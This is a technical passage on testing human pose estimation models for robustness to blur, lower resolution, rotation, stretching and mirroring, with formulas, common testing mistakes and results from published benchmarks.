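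The line also has to extend equally far in both directions. Otherwise the whole picture shifts, and a correct model appears to make errors. A 20-pixel kernel has no middle pixel and moves everything by half a pixel, which is one reason Kornia, an image-processing library built on PyTorch, requires an odd kernel size. Kornia also has a direction setting that weights one end of the line more heavily. If the weights fall evenly to zero from one end to the other, the content of the picture moves by about a sixth of the kernel's length. To check for a shift, a tester can blur a black image containing a single white pixel. The output is a picture of the kernel, and its centre of mass should lie on the original pixel.

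The angle of the blur causes smaller problems. A 5 × 5 pixel grid can't hold an exact 40° line, so the software either picks the nearest pixels, which makes the line jagged, or spreads the weight over neighbouring pixels, which adds some blur across the direction of motion. The diagonal of a 20 × 20 kernel is about 28 pixels long, so when Pu and colleagues compare horizontal, vertical and diagonal blur, the diagonal blur is about 40% longer than the other two.

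Other blurs use differently shaped kernels, or none at all:

- Defocus blur averages all pixels within a disc of radius R, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc.
- Gaussian blur gives a pixel at distance r the weight exp(−r²/2σ²), so nearby pixels count most. The ImageNet-C code includes it, but it isn't one of the 15 corruptions that Wang and colleagues used.
- Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random between two light Gaussian blurs.
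- Zoom blur averages the picture with a series of copies enlarged about its centre. No single kernel describes it, because the smear grows with distance from the centre.

| Suite | Blur | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| MET-POSE | Motion, length k | 5, 7 and 9 at 0°, 40°, 70° and 100°; 11 at 0°, 70° and 100° |
| Pu and colleagues | Motion, 20 × 20 kernel | Horizontal, vertical and diagonal, on 244 × 244 images |
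| ImageNet-C and Ma and colleagues | Motion, radius and σ | (10, 3), (15, 5), (15, 8), (15, 12), (20, 15) |
| ImageNet-C | Defocus, radius R | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| ImageNet-C | Gaussian, σ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| ImageNet-C | Zoom, largest enlargement | About 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.30 |

The same motion blur settings can produce different blur in different implementations. The original ImageNet-C code used Wand, a Python interface to ImageMagick. The `imagecorruptions` package on PyPI replaces that step with its own code and accepts images of any shape. YAMLE has a third version, whose kernel is labelled "horizontal" but fills a column of the grid. After a random rotation of up to 45° in either direction, its smears are closer to vertical than to horizontal. A tester can use the white-pixel check to identify which version they have.

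### Blur length and body size

The kernel in ImageNet-C is 2 × radius + 1 pixels long, but its Gaussian weights make the ends faint. At severity 1, the 21-pixel kernel blurs about as much as an evenly weighted line of 10 pixels, judged by the standard deviation of the weights. For severities 2 to 5, the equivalent lengths in YAMLE's version are 17, 24, 28 and 36 pixels. The radius is a poor measure of blur strength because it stays at 15 from severity 2 to severity 4.

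The table below divides these lengths by the height of the person.

| Blur | Length | Person 60 px tall | Person 400 px tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET-POSE, shortest | 5 px | 8% | 1% |
| MET-POSE, longest | 11 px | 18% | 3% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 10 px | 17% | 3% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 24 px | 40% | 6% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 36 px | 60% | 9% |

Relative to body size, the mildest ImageNet-C setting thus blurs the small person nearly twice as much as the strongest blurs the large one. Shoulder width is a little under a quarter of a person's height, so MET-POSE's longest blur covers about 80% of the small person's shoulder width and 12% of the large person's. A score averaged over people of all sizes mixes these cases, which is easily avoided by reporting results separately by body height.

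Whether k should be the same for everyone depends on how the camera moved. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticises the usual practice of blurring the whole image equally, regardless of distance from the camera, and uses depth information to generate more realistic corruptions. When a camera slides sideways, a person twice as far away is blurred by half as many pixels but also appears half as tall, so the blur is the same fraction of each body. When a camera turns or shakes, near and far people are blurred by about the same number of pixels, which is a larger fraction of a distant person's body. A fixed k is therefore reasonable for a shaky camera, but k should scale with each person's height for a camera on a moving vehicle.

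### Why a smeared limb is hard to place

The grey sleeve from the earlier example has a pixel value of 64, and the wall behind it has a value of 80. An 11-pixel blur turns the 16-level step at the sleeve's edge into a ramp of about 1.5 levels per pixel. With a 36-pixel blur, the slope is less than half a level per pixel, and rounding turns the ramp into flat strips, so the arm no longer has a single edge.

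Blur also reduces the contrast of thin limbs. If a distant person's forearm is 5 pixels wide, an 11-pixel blur across it mixes some wall into every pixel of the sleeve. The darkest pixel rises from 64 to 73, and its difference from the wall falls from 16 levels to 7.

Blur in one direction makes a joint harder to locate along that direction. When an arm hangs straight down, horizontal blur smears both of its long edges. Vertical blur leaves them sharp but smears the end of the sleeve, which helps to mark the height of the wrist. A suite with only horizontal blur would hardly test how well an estimator finds that height.

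Blur can also make the model drop a keypoint. As *Low-resolution Human Pose Estimation* (2021) explains, heatmap networks are usually trained to reproduce a bell-shaped bump of fixed width around each label, with a penalty equal to the squared difference. If the wrist could be anywhere along a smear, the network minimizes this penalty by averaging the bumps for all the possible positions, which produces one long, low ridge.

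To estimate the height of the ridge, suppose the bump has a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 heatmap cells, and the wrist is equally likely to be anywhere along the smear. The crop is 64 cells high whatever the person's size, so an 11-pixel blur covers 1.8 cells on the 400-pixel person and 11.7 cells on the 60-pixel person. The peak falls to 0.97 for the large person and 0.43 for the small one. This estimate is pessimistic because a real network also uses the rest of the body to narrow down the position. But Farooq and colleagues discard keypoints with a confidence below 0.4, and in such a system a slightly longer blur could remove the small person's wrist from the output.

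Zoom blur makes the label doubtful. At severity 5, a point at distance r from the image centre smears outwards to 1.3r, while the human label stays at r, the inner end of the smear. For a foot 240 pixels below the centre, the smear is 72 pixels long, and its average position is 33 pixels below the label. A model that predicted the middle of the smear would lose points for a sensible answer. This mismatch may explain part of the very low zoom blur scores in the labelled benchmark. A tester who needs zoom blur could accept any point along the smear as correct.

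### Lowering the resolution

The simplest resolution test shrinks the picture by a factor f and gives the smaller version to the model. Duran and colleagues define their rule this way, with f set to every tenth from 0.1 to 0.9, plus 0.95 and 0.98. Pixelation shrinks the picture and then enlarges it to its original size, which leaves visible blocks. ImageNet-C and the tests by Ma and colleagues shrink it to 60%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 25% of its original width and height, so each block measures 4 × 4 pixels at the strongest level.

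Enlarging the shrunken picture again restores its original dimensions but not the lost detail. This matters if the software has rules in pixels, such as a minimum size for a detected person. Without the enlargement, a tester can't tell whether the model failed for lack of detail or because one of these rules rejected the small figure.

The interpolation method, which determines how the software computes new pixels from old ones, affects the test both when the picture is shrunk and when it is enlarged. For example, a picture shrunk to 25% might show a finger 2 pixels wide, with the value 200, in front of the wall at 80. A method that averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels gives 140 if the finger falls within one column of blocks, so the finger remains but is fainter. A method that copies one pixel from each block gives either 200 or 80, so after enlargement the finger is either twice as wide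 or missing.

When enlarging, nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each small pixel into a block, which adds sharp edges that were never in the scene and moves real edges to the borders of blocks. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image. A model could fail on the first because of the false edges and on the second because the true edges are weak. Ma and colleagues specify nearest-neighbour for enlarging but don't name the method for shrinking. YAMLE's code uses a box filter for both steps, which averages pixels when shrinking and produces blocks when enlarging. For weak video connections, the bilinear version is usually closer to what a viewer sees, since video players tend to smooth the picture when they scale it up.

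Lowering the resolution can also introduce position errors. If the software keeps the top-left pixel of each 4 × 4 block and fills the block with it, the content moves 1.5 pixels right and down on average. That is 2.5% of the height of a 60-pixel person and under 0.4% for a 400-pixel person. YAMLE's version assumes a square image. With an image size of 720, a 1280 × 720 photograph becomes 720 × 720, which unintentionally squeezes the person. The PyPI package avoids this problem.

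### Source resolution and input size

If a person is 60 pixels tall and the crop around them is 60 × 45 (height first, as in the rest of this section), a top-down model with a 256 × 192 input enlarges the crop 4.3 times in each direction. Each source pixel becomes about 18 input pixels, which add no new information. The heatmap is 64 × 48, a quarter of the input size in each direction, so one cell covers 60/64 = 0.94 source pixels in each direction. For a 400-pixel person, the same cell covers 6.25.

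The heatmap grid is therefore finer for the small person in source pixels, but relative to the body its spacing is the same for both people, at 1/64 of the crop's height. The small person is harder because the image lacks detail, which a finer heatmap can't supply.

Shrinking the photograph reduces the detail the network receives only once the crop is smaller than the network's input. With an input 256 pixels high, the 400-pixel person reaches that point at f = 0.64, and the 512-pixel person in the example photograph reaches it at 0.5. MET-POSE's restricted set contains the factors 0.7 and 0.2, and only 0.2 would test the estimator much on the person in the example.

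*HUI360* (2026), a dataset of people filmed by a robot's 360° camera, shows how much this depends on the model. After the usual 25% enlargement, 26% of the boxes around people were less than 256 pixels high, 73% were between 256 and 1,024, and 0.4% were higher. *HUI360* ran ViTPose, with an input of 256 × 192, and Sapiens, with 1024 × 768, on these boxes. ViTPose shrank most people, while Sapiens enlarged nearly all of them. If the footage had half the resolution, ViTPose would lose no detail on a person 600 pixels high, but Sapiens would lose detail on almost everyone.

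Reducing the input size increases the heatmap's rounding error, also called quantisation error. *Heatmap Regression via Randomized Rounding* (2020) attributes this error to shrinking the picture to the input size and shrinking the network's internal maps. The next table shows the worst case, where the true keypoint lies at the corner of a cell and the software returns the cell's centre. The table assumes a person with the same build as in the example photograph. Similarity is the per-keypoint term of OKS.

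| Input | Heatmap | One cell, 60 px person | One cell, 400 px person | Eye similarity | Wrist similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 × 288 | 96 × 72 | 0.6 px | 4.2 px | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 256 × 192 | 64 × 48 | 0.9 px | 6.3 px | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 128 × 96 | 32 × 24 | 1.9 px | 12.5 px | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 64 × 48 | 16 × 12 | 3.8 px | 25 px | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The similarities don't depend on the person's height, because OKS scales its tolerance with body size. Rounding hardly matters at 256 × 192, but at 64 × 48 it can ruin an eye keypoint even if the network has found the right cell. Methods for small inputs therefore concentrate on the last step. *SimCC* (2021), one of the methods that sort each coordinate into bins instead of using a heatmap, can make the bins narrower than an input pixel. It beat heatmap methods at four input sizes from 64 × 64 to 384 × 288, most clearly at the small ones.

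Model rankings can also change with input size. In *Heatmap Regression via Randomized Rounding*, U-Net did better than a small HRNet at 64 × 64 but significantly worse at 256 × 256. A tester choosing a model for a phone should therefore test it at the input size it will use on the phone.

### Does a larger input make a model more robust?

Ma and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two HRNets and two versions of SimpleBaseline, which adds a few enlarging layers to a standard image network called ResNet. They tested each model with inputs of 256 × 192 and 384 × 288. The last column gives mRR, the average share of clean AP that a model keeps under corruption.

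| Model | Clean AP | AP over all corruptions | mRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBaseline, ResNet-50 | 71.8 → 73.1 | 52.3 → 51.2 | 72.8% → 70.0% |
| SimpleBaseline, ResNet-152 | 73.6 → 75.1 | 54.8 → 55.3 | 74.5% → 73.6% |
| HRNet, smaller | 74.9 → 76.1 | 56.3 → 57.3 | 75.2% → 75.2% |
| HRNet, larger | 75.6 → 76.7 | 57.5 → 57.7 | 76.1% → 75.2% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger input makes models more susceptible to corruption, but only ResNet-50 scored lower on corrupted images when given the larger input. The other three models gained 0.2 to 0.9 points on corrupted images and 1.1 to 1.5 on clean ones, so a user who wants the highest score on poor footage would still pick the larger input for them. Most of the benefit of a larger input seems to disappear when the footage is poor.

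A likely reason is that shrinking a crop averages away some of the damage. For a person 512 pixels tall, each input pixel at 256 × 192 covers four source pixels, and averaging them halves random noise. At 384 × 288, each covers fewer than two, and the noise falls by only a quarter. Pixelation behaves similarly. Blocks 4 source pixels wide shrink to 2 input pixels at the smaller size but only to 3 at the larger, so their false edges are easier to see.

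Results from Wang and colleagues in 2021 fit this explanation. As the input grew from 128 × 96 to 256 × 192 and then 384 × 288, the smaller HRNet's AP on clean images rose from 66.9 to 74.4 and then 75.7. On pixelated images it rose from 57.2 to 59.4, then fell to 58.1. The loss from pixelation grew from 9.7 points at the smallest size to 17.6 at the largest, partly because shrinking images to the smallest size had already removed much of the detail that pixelation removes. A small loss under pixelation can therefore mean that the model never used fine detail, so it helps to read the loss next to the clean score.

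### Small figures in recent work

Drones provide many of the real cases because they film people from far away. *Real-time body pose non-verbal communication with a consistency-based reliability measure*, a June 2026 paper on signalling to drones with the body, filmed nine people in 4K, one per clip, and ran a YOLO pose model on the footage. The model found about 16 of the 17 COCO keypoints at 20 to 30 metres, and the count declined gradually beyond 40 metres as the figures shrank. The count also fell below 12 when the person was closer than 10 metres, because parts of the body lay outside the area the software processed. The viewing angle changes with distance, so this isn't a pure test of resolution, but the gradual decline is consistent with the arithmetic above.

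Farooq and colleagues reported a similar pattern in aerial images in January 2026. Joints in low-resolution crops often had such weak heatmap peaks that the study's 0.4 threshold removed them. Measuring only how far the remaining keypoints move would miss these losses, so a test should also count how many keypoints still exceed the model's confidence threshold after shrinking.

Models built for small figures do much better than the general-purpose ones. *STAR-Pose* (2025) combines pose estimation with super-resolution, in which a network enlarges a picture and fills in likely detail, and it draws on several video frames. On PoseTrack 2018, a set of labelled videos, it reached a mean AP of 71.6 at 128 × 96 and 67.4 at 64 × 48, which has a quarter of the pixels. It led the other methods by at least 5.2% at the smaller size and took 32.4 milliseconds per frame. Neighbouring frames can show detail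 that any single frame lacks, so a test that shrinks single images may overstate how much accuracy a video-based system loses.

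## Rotation

Rotation moves every keypoint except one at the centre of rotation. The formula for the new positions is short, but testers often make one of two mistakes when applying it.

### The formula and its sign

Image coordinates usually start at the top-left corner, with y increasing downwards. If the software turns the image anticlockwise by an angle θ about a centre (a, b), a keypoint at (x, y) should move to

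x′ = a + (x − a)·cos θ + (y − b)·sin θ

y′ = b − (x − a)·sin θ + (y − b)·cos θ

A frame 720 pixels wide and 480 high has its centre at (360, 240). If a person's nose is at (360, 96), 144 pixels above the centre, rotating the frame 10° anticlockwise about its centre moves the nose 25 pixels left and 2 down, to (335, 98).

Geometry textbooks give the two sine terms the opposite signs because their y axis points up. On an image, the textbook version moves the expected nose 25 pixels to the right, 50 pixels from the real one. Conventions also differ between tools. Duran and colleagues describe coordinates that start at the bottom left, and in PyTorch's torchvision library a positive angle means anticlockwise in the `rotate` function but clockwise in `affine`. Repeating the white-pixel check described for blur, with the pixel at (360, 96), shows which sign is correct.

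### Rotating fractions of the frame

The other mistake, which is harder to spot, is to put MediaPipe's coordinates straight into the formula with a centre of (0.5, 0.5). MediaPipe returns x as a fraction of the image's width and y as a fraction of its height.

In the example, the nose is at (0.5, 0.2), which is 0.3 above the centre. A 10° turn moves it sideways by 0.3 × sin 10° = 0.052, or 37.5 pixels at the image width of 720, but the nose in the picture moved only 25 pixels. The calculation overstates the shift because it multiplies a fraction of the height by the width. In this image, 0.3 of the height is 144 pixels, while 0.3 of the width is 216.

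The gap is 12.5 pixels. If the person's shoulders are 60 pixels apart, that is 0.21 of the shoulder width, so a test that allows 0.2 would reject a perfect prediction of the nose. The gap grows with the angle:

| Angle | Correct sideways move | Move computed from fractions | Gap, in shoulder widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 12.5 px | 18.8 px | 0.10 |
| 10° | 25.0 px | 37.5 px | 0.21 |
| 15° | 37.3 px | 55.9 px | 0.31 |
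| 25° | 60.9 px | 91.3 px | 0.51 |

Rotating keypoints while their coordinates are normalized by image width and height distorts the pose on non-square images. The resulting error is easy to mistake for a weakness in the model, because models are expected to get worse as the tilt increases. It disappears on square images, so a tester who suspects it can pad the images to a square and run the test again. The fix is to multiply the coordinates by width and height, rotate them in pixels, and convert them back if necessary. In *On the Role of Rotation Equivariance in Monocular 2D-to-3D Human Pose Lifting*, Melnyk, Le and colleagues (2026) avoid the same distortion by dividing both coordinates by a single number, and they prove that this scaling preserves rotations.

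### Corners, cut-off limbs and the person box

A turned rectangle no longer fits its frame. The software has to put something in the uncovered corners, and the original corners fall outside. There are several ways to handle this:

- Filling the corners with black is simple, but adds long straight edges that no tilted camera would produce.
- Reflecting the picture into the corners hides the edges but can create an extra arm or a second head.
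- Enlarging the canvas keeps the whole picture. At 10°, the 720 × 480 frame needs about 792 × 598 pixels, and every expected keypoint shifts by a further 36 pixels across and 59 down.
- Cropping to the largest upright rectangle without empty corners gives the most natural picture. It keeps 71% of the frame's area at 10° but only 44% at 25°.

To find out whether the missing corners cause the failures, a tester can rotate the picture by 10°, save it, and rotate it back. This leaves an upright picture with missing corners and a little blur from resampling. If the model also fails on this picture, tilt isn't the cause.

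Rotation can also move limbs out of the frame. A 10° anticlockwise turn takes an ankle at (210, 470) to (252, 493), which is below the bottom edge, while a 10° clockwise turn keeps it in view. Testing both directions helps to catch such cases, and the scoring should leave out the lost keypoints. Keypoints within 240 pixels of the centre of this frame stay inside at every angle, because rotation doesn't change their distance from the centre.

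For a top-down model, what a rotation test measures depends on how the person box is drawn. If the tester rotates the box with the image and crops along its tilted sides, the person is upright in the crop and the pose network gets almost the same input as before. Drawing a new upright box keeps the tilt but usually makes the person smaller in the crop. In the earlier example photograph, the person's box was 300 pixels wide and 512 high. After a quarter turn it is 512 wide and 300 high, and a network like HRNet, which needs upright crops with a 4:3 height-to-width ratio, has to extend it to 512 × 683. The body is then at 75% of its former scale in the network's input, so the test combines rotation with a loss of resolution.

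To test the pose network alone, a tester can rotate the crop window instead of the photograph. MMPose, OpenMMLab's open-source pose toolkit, does this during training, as OpenMMLab's *Customize Data Transformation and Augmentation* explains. The corners of the rotated crop contain real scenery unless the person stands near the edge of the photograph.

### The angles that models train on

The survey *Single Person Pose Estimation* (2021) gives −30° to 30° as the typical range for random rotation in training. Sun and colleagues used −45° to 45° for HRNet. *AHAP* (2026), a method for reconstructing people in 3D from several cameras, still uses 30°.

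Other training recipes use larger rotations. By default, OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpose.datasets.transforms.common_transforms* rotates 60% of the training samples by up to 80° in either direction. *ViTPose* (2022) follows MMPose's default training settings and gives no range of its own, so it probably trained on rotations of this size too. *RTMPose* (2023), a fast model for real-time use, sets its rotation factor to 80 for the first 180 passes over the data and uses a small range for the last 30, to bring training closer to real images.

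The rotation factor in a configuration file can be smaller than the largest allowed angle. In older versions of MMPose, a factor of 40 allows rotations of up to 80° because the code doubles it. EasyCV, another toolkit with the same transform, draws the angle from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40° and clips the result at 80°. This rotates about 16% of all training samples by more than 45°. The newer MMPose code draws from a flatter distribution, which raises the share to about 23%.

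Even a wide range of rotations can leave some angles poorly covered if training rarely samples them. *Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training* (2018) replaced random rotations with ones that a second network selected to be difficult for the pose network. As training continued, the pose network's error became more even across angles.

All of these recipes easily cover a camera tilt of 5° to 25°, but none goes beyond 80°, so they don't cover a person who is upside down.

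### Turning the person upright first

BlazePose, the body model behind MediaPipe, turns the person upright before locating the keypoints (Bazarevsky, Grishchenko and colleagues, 2020). Its detector finds the face and predicts the midpoint between the hips, the size of a circle around the whole person, and the angle of the line from the hips to the shoulders. The software then rotates the image until that line is vertical and crops a square with the hips in the middle. Because the person in the crop is always roughly upright, the developers limited the range of angles in training, which let them use a smaller and faster network to locate the keypoints.

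If the detector estimates the angle correctly, the keypoint network receives nearly the same crop however the photograph is turned. A rotation test on MediaPipe therefore mostly tests the detector, which relies on a visible head. Results can also differ between video and still images. In video, BlazePose takes the angle from the previous frame's keypoints, so it may follow a body that turns over gradually, even though the detector would fail on a single still image of the same body.

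Bazarevsky and colleagues compared BlazePose with OpenPose on two sets of 1,000 images, counting a keypoint as correct if its error was within 20% of the torso size. On everyday poses, OpenPose scored 87.8% and the larger BlazePose model 84.1%. On yoga and fitness poses, BlazePose scored 84.5% and OpenPose 83.4%. Rotating people upright may have helped BlazePose there, but 25,000 of its 85,000 training images showed fitness exercises, so its lead can't be attributed to that step alone.

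### Upside-down people

Cao, Hidalgo and colleagues (2018), in *OpenPose*, examined their system's mistakes and found that it usually fails on upside-down people. Adding more rotation in training seemed to solve part of the problem, but it lowered overall accuracy on the COCO validation images by about 5%. They judged the improvement by eye and gave no score for upside-down people. The loss is understandable, since COCO consists mostly of upright people and a network that has to handle every orientation has less capacity left for the usual one. As an alternative, they suggested running the network on several rotated copies of the image and keeping the most confident poses.

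Zwölfer, Wandt and colleagues (2021), in *Improved 2D Keypoint Detection in Out-of-Balance and Fall Situations*, built on this suggestion to study injuries in ski racing. They labelled 533 frames from seven videos in which a racer skis normally, loses balance and falls. Their method has four steps:

1. Rotate each video in steps of 10°, which gives 36 versions, and run the pose estimator on all of them.
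2. Turn the keypoints back to the original orientation, so that each joint has up to 36 candidate positions.
3. Predict where the joint should be from its position and speed in the previous frames.
4. Average the 12 candidates nearest to the prediction, giving more weight to the confident ones.

They tried this on two estimators, DCPose and AlphaPose, without retraining either. The table shows each score before and after the extra steps. PCK here counts a keypoint as correct if its error is within 20% of the torso's size.

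| Model and score | Normal skiing | Out of balance | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPose, PCK | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.72 |
| DCPose, AP | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.34 |
| AlphaPose, PCK | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| AlphaPose, AP | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.30 → 0.34 |

Orientation explains some of the failures in falls, since the same pixels gave better keypoints from another angle. It's unclear how much, because the prediction from previous frames can also fill in a joint that the estimator missed at every angle. The gains are probably slightly inflated too, as Zwölfer and colleagues tuned the number of candidates and the filter's settings for the best result on these same 533 frames. More than a quarter of the keypoints in falls were still wrong afterwards, and both estimators had the same scores. This is consistent with a limit set by snow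 spray, blur and hidden limbs, which rotation can't fix.

The extra candidates made AlphaPose worse on normal skiing, so Zwölfer and colleagues recommend the method only for difficult frames. It requires 36 runs per frame.

The 36 candidates are also useful to someone who only wants to test a model. They lay close together in normal skiing, spread out in falls, and formed two clusters when the estimator confused one joint with another. A tester without labels could use the spread to find the frames that most need checking.

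### Rotation tests from 2025 and 2026

The OpenPose and skiing results are for models from 2021 or earlier, and recent rotation tests mostly measure something else. Duran and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 5°, 10°, 15° and 25° but tested only MediaPipe. On film stills, for each of the other rules in the restricted suite, at least 95% of the images that broke it also broke the 10° rule. That overlap is high enough that the arithmetic above is worth checking first.

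Melnyk and colleagues (2026) tested lifting networks, which convert 2D keypoints into a 3D skeleton. They rotated the keypoints, not the images, by random angles over the full circle. One standard network's average error rose from 62.9 to 209.6 millimetres. After training on rotated poses, its error was about 64 millimetres on both upright and rotated poses. Turning each pose upright before lifting, much as BlazePose does with images, gave an error of 63.6 millimetres in both cases.

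So a 2D estimator can pass a rotation test while a 3D system that uses its output fails on the same picture. Full-circle training added only about 1.3 millimetres of error on upright poses here, whereas OpenPose lost 5%. That may be because a lifting network handles only 16 points, but an image network has to learn what a turned face or knee looks like.

Melnyk and colleagues also checked at 24 evenly spaced angles whether the output turned exactly with the input. After rotation training, it still didn't, although accuracy was nearly constant across the angles. The same can happen with images, and a metamorphic test would then detect small differences that a score against human labels doesn't show.

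Photographs are also sometimes rotated by accident. Phones often save a picture sideways with a tag that tells software how to display it, and if a program ignores the tag, an upright person appears sideways to the model. *Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026) tested models that work out camera positions from sets of 12 photographs and found that a few rotated photographs lowered every model's accuracy. It recommends applying the tag or, if there is none, estimating the direction of gravity from the picture. Gravity estimators mostly miss upside-down photographs, which need a separate check.

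### Separating camera tilt from inverted bodies

A 10° rotation simulates a phone held at an angle. HRNet and similar models were trained on much larger rotations, so a large error at 10° is a reason to check the expected keypoints, the corners and the person box first. If all of those are correct, the model or its detector is unstable in a range where users will expect it to work.

A 180° turn tests whether the model can handle orientations that its training left out, and most models will probably do badly. Tilt and 180° turns need separate scores, because an average would make it hard to tell a serious problem with tilt from the expected failure at 180°. The turn doesn't change the keypoint names, so the left wrist is still the left wrist. Mirroring a picture both left–right and top–bottom is the same as turning it 180°, so a tester who swaps the left and right labels after doing both will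 penalise correct answers.

An upside-down photograph differs from a photograph of a handstand. Turning the photograph also inverts the room and the lighting, and makes the person's hair seem to fall upwards. In a real handstand the floor is still at the bottom, the arms carry the weight, and loose clothing slides towards the head. A 180° rotation imitates a ceiling camera mounted the wrong way up fairly well, but testing on gymnastics or falls requires pictures of people who really are inverted. Melnyk and colleagues, for instance, had to give their lifting networks reference keypoints for handstand and cartwheel videos because their 2D detector did poorly on those videos.

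Rotation can help diagnose failures on such pictures. If the model misses the joints in a handstand, the tester can turn the photograph by 180° and run the model again. If it then finds them, orientation was the problem, and rotating the person upright first, as BlazePose does, or running the model at several rotations may solve it. If it still misses them, the cause is more likely the unusual pose or hidden limbs, and the model needs training pictures of such poses.

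## Stretching and mirroring

Stretching and mirroring move the keypoints, as rotation does, but their formulas are even shorter. With stretching, it is hard to know whether the distortion reaches the network. Mirroring also swaps the left and right keypoint names.

### The stretch mapping and its settings

Stretching an image by a factor w in width and h in height moves a keypoint from (x, y) to

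x′ = x·w, y′ = y·h

Image libraries usually measure positions from the edge of the first pixel when they resize, so multiplying a pixel coordinate by the stretch factor w gives a result that is off by (w − 1)/2 pixels. That is at most 0.2 pixels for factors between 0.6 and 1.4. Stretching doesn't change coordinates expressed as fractions of the frame, and *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* uses this relation.

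MET-POSE has 12 stretch settings, each written as a height factor followed by a width factor. The table sorts them by how wide a standing person becomes relative to their height, where 1 is the original proportion.

| Relative width | Settings (h, w) |
|---|---|
| 1.67 | (0.6, 1) |
| 1.40 | (1, 1.4) |
| 1.25 | (0.8, 1) and (1, 1.25) |
| 1.22 | (0.9, 1.1) |
| 1.11 | (0.95, 1.05) |
| 0.90 | (1.05, 0.95) |
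| 0.82 | (1.1, 0.9) |
| 0.80 | (1, 0.8) and (1.25, 1) |
| 0.71 | (1.4, 1) |
| 0.60 | (1, 0.6) |

OpenCV's resize function takes the width first, so a tester who copies these pairs without swapping them gets squat people instead of thin ones.

Two of the shapes appear twice, at different sizes. If a model fails on (1, 0.8) but not on (1.25, 1), which has the same shape but more pixels, the number of pixels probably matters more than the shape. On film stills, 88% of the images that broke the rule for (1, 0.8) also broke the rule for (1.25, 1), which suggests that shape mattered more there. All three stretches in the restricted set, (1.25, 1), (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.6), make people narrower, so it includes no pictures that are too wide.

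Both kinds of distortion occur in real footage:

- **Wrong pixel aspect ratio.** A widescreen European DVD stores frames of 720 × 576 pixels, which the player should widen to about 1024 × 576. Software that reads the stored frames directly gets people at 70% of their proper width.
- **Video in the wrong frame.** Filling a 16:9 screen with 4:3 video makes people a third too wide.
- **Careless resizing.** An application that shrinks a 1280 × 720 frame to 256 × 256 leaves people at 56% of their proper width, which is narrower than anything in MET-POSE.

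Stretching also distorts errors measured in shoulder widths. If a squeeze to 60% reduces the distance between the shoulders from 120 to 72 pixels, a vertical error of 15 pixels rises from 0.13 to 0.21 shoulder widths, although the model's vertical accuracy hasn't changed. To avoid this, the tester can divide the predicted coordinates by w and h and measure the error in the original picture.

### Does the distortion reach the network?

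HRNet and similar models preserve the crop's proportions, so the distortion reaches the network. The person in the example has a box 300 pixels wide and 512 high, which becomes 150 × 256 in the network's input. After a squeeze to 60% of the width, the box is 180 pixels wide. The software still extends it to 384 × 512, so the person becomes 90 × 256. After a stretch to 140%, the box is too wide for the crop's shape, so the software adds height and the person becomes 192 × 234, which is wider and slightly shorter than the original. Random scaling in training normally enlarges or shrinks a crop equally in both directions, so it doesn't prepare a network for this distortion.

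Other software resizes every person box to the input size without preserving its proportions. Boxes of 300 × 512 and 180 × 512 both become 192 × 256, so the network receives almost the same picture. The stretch test therefore reveals no problem, even though the software distorts ordinary photographs too. For example, someone lying down in a box 512 wide and 300 high ends up at 44% of their proper width relative to height.

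Squashing can also add to the stretch. If an application cuts a 720 × 720 square from the middle of each frame and squashes it to 192 × 256, people end up at 75% of their proper width. If the tester has already narrowed the frame to 60% of its width, they end up at 45%. A stretch to 133% restores normal proportions, so the model may do better on the stretched frame than on the original. A metamorphic test would report a violation in both cases.

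To check whether the software preserves proportions when it resizes images, a tester can draw a circle on a test frame and save the picture that enters the network. If the circle has become an ellipse, the tester should fix the resizing before testing the model.

### Mirroring and the left–right swap

Mirroring an image W pixels wide from left to right moves a keypoint to

x′ = W − 1 − x, y′ = y

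Mirroring an image left to right moves a point from x to W − 1 − x, where W is the width in pixels, because columns are numbered from 0 to W − 1. If x is a fraction of the width, the point moves to 1 − x.

Beginners often miss the second step, swapping the left and right names. A mirrored photograph of someone raising their left hand appears to show them raising their right, so a correct model should call that hand the right one.

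Suppose the person in the example photograph faces the camera with one arm raised, and the model finds every keypoint perfectly in both the original and the mirrored picture. Suppose also that the left and right labels are not swapped after mirroring. The photograph is 1280 pixels wide, so mirroring moves a point at x to x′ = 1279 − x.

| Keypoint | Original | Model's output, mirrored | Expected, no swap | Error, no swap | Expected, with swap |
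|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | (650, 140) | (629, 140) | (629, 140) | 0 px | (629, 140) |
| Left shoulder | (710, 200) | (689, 200) | (569, 200) | 120 px | (689, 200) |
| Right shoulder | (590, 200) | (569, 200) | (689, 200) | 120 px | (569, 200) |
| Left wrist | (700, 420) | (739, 260) | (579, 420) | 226 px | (739, 260) |
| Right wrist | (540, 260) | (579, 420) | (739, 260) | 226 px | (579, 420) |

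If the left and right joints are not swapped after mirroring, a perfect model has a median error of 120 pixels, a full shoulder width. Swapping them reduces every error to zero. Omitting the swap causes little error on people in profile, because their left and right joints nearly coincide, so the results can look as if the model has trouble with people who face the camera.

In COCO's list, every keypoint except the nose has a left or right counterpart. For MediaPipe's hands, the whole left-hand set swaps with the right-hand set, and the points keep their order within each hand. The face points need a table of matching pairs.

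Mirroring the picture twice doesn't catch a missing swap of the left and right labels, because the two omissions cancel out. A better check is to draw the expected points on the mirrored picture, with left and right in different colours. If the person faces the camera, the left points should be on the right side of the picture.

MET-POSE's description of its mirror rule mentions only the coordinates, but its code presumably also swaps the left and right keypoint names. Without the swap, almost every signer facing the camera would have failed, yet only about 0.01% of the sign language frames broke the mirror or greyscale rule for body keypoints at a threshold of 0.2.

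### Why a mirrored heatmap doesn't line up

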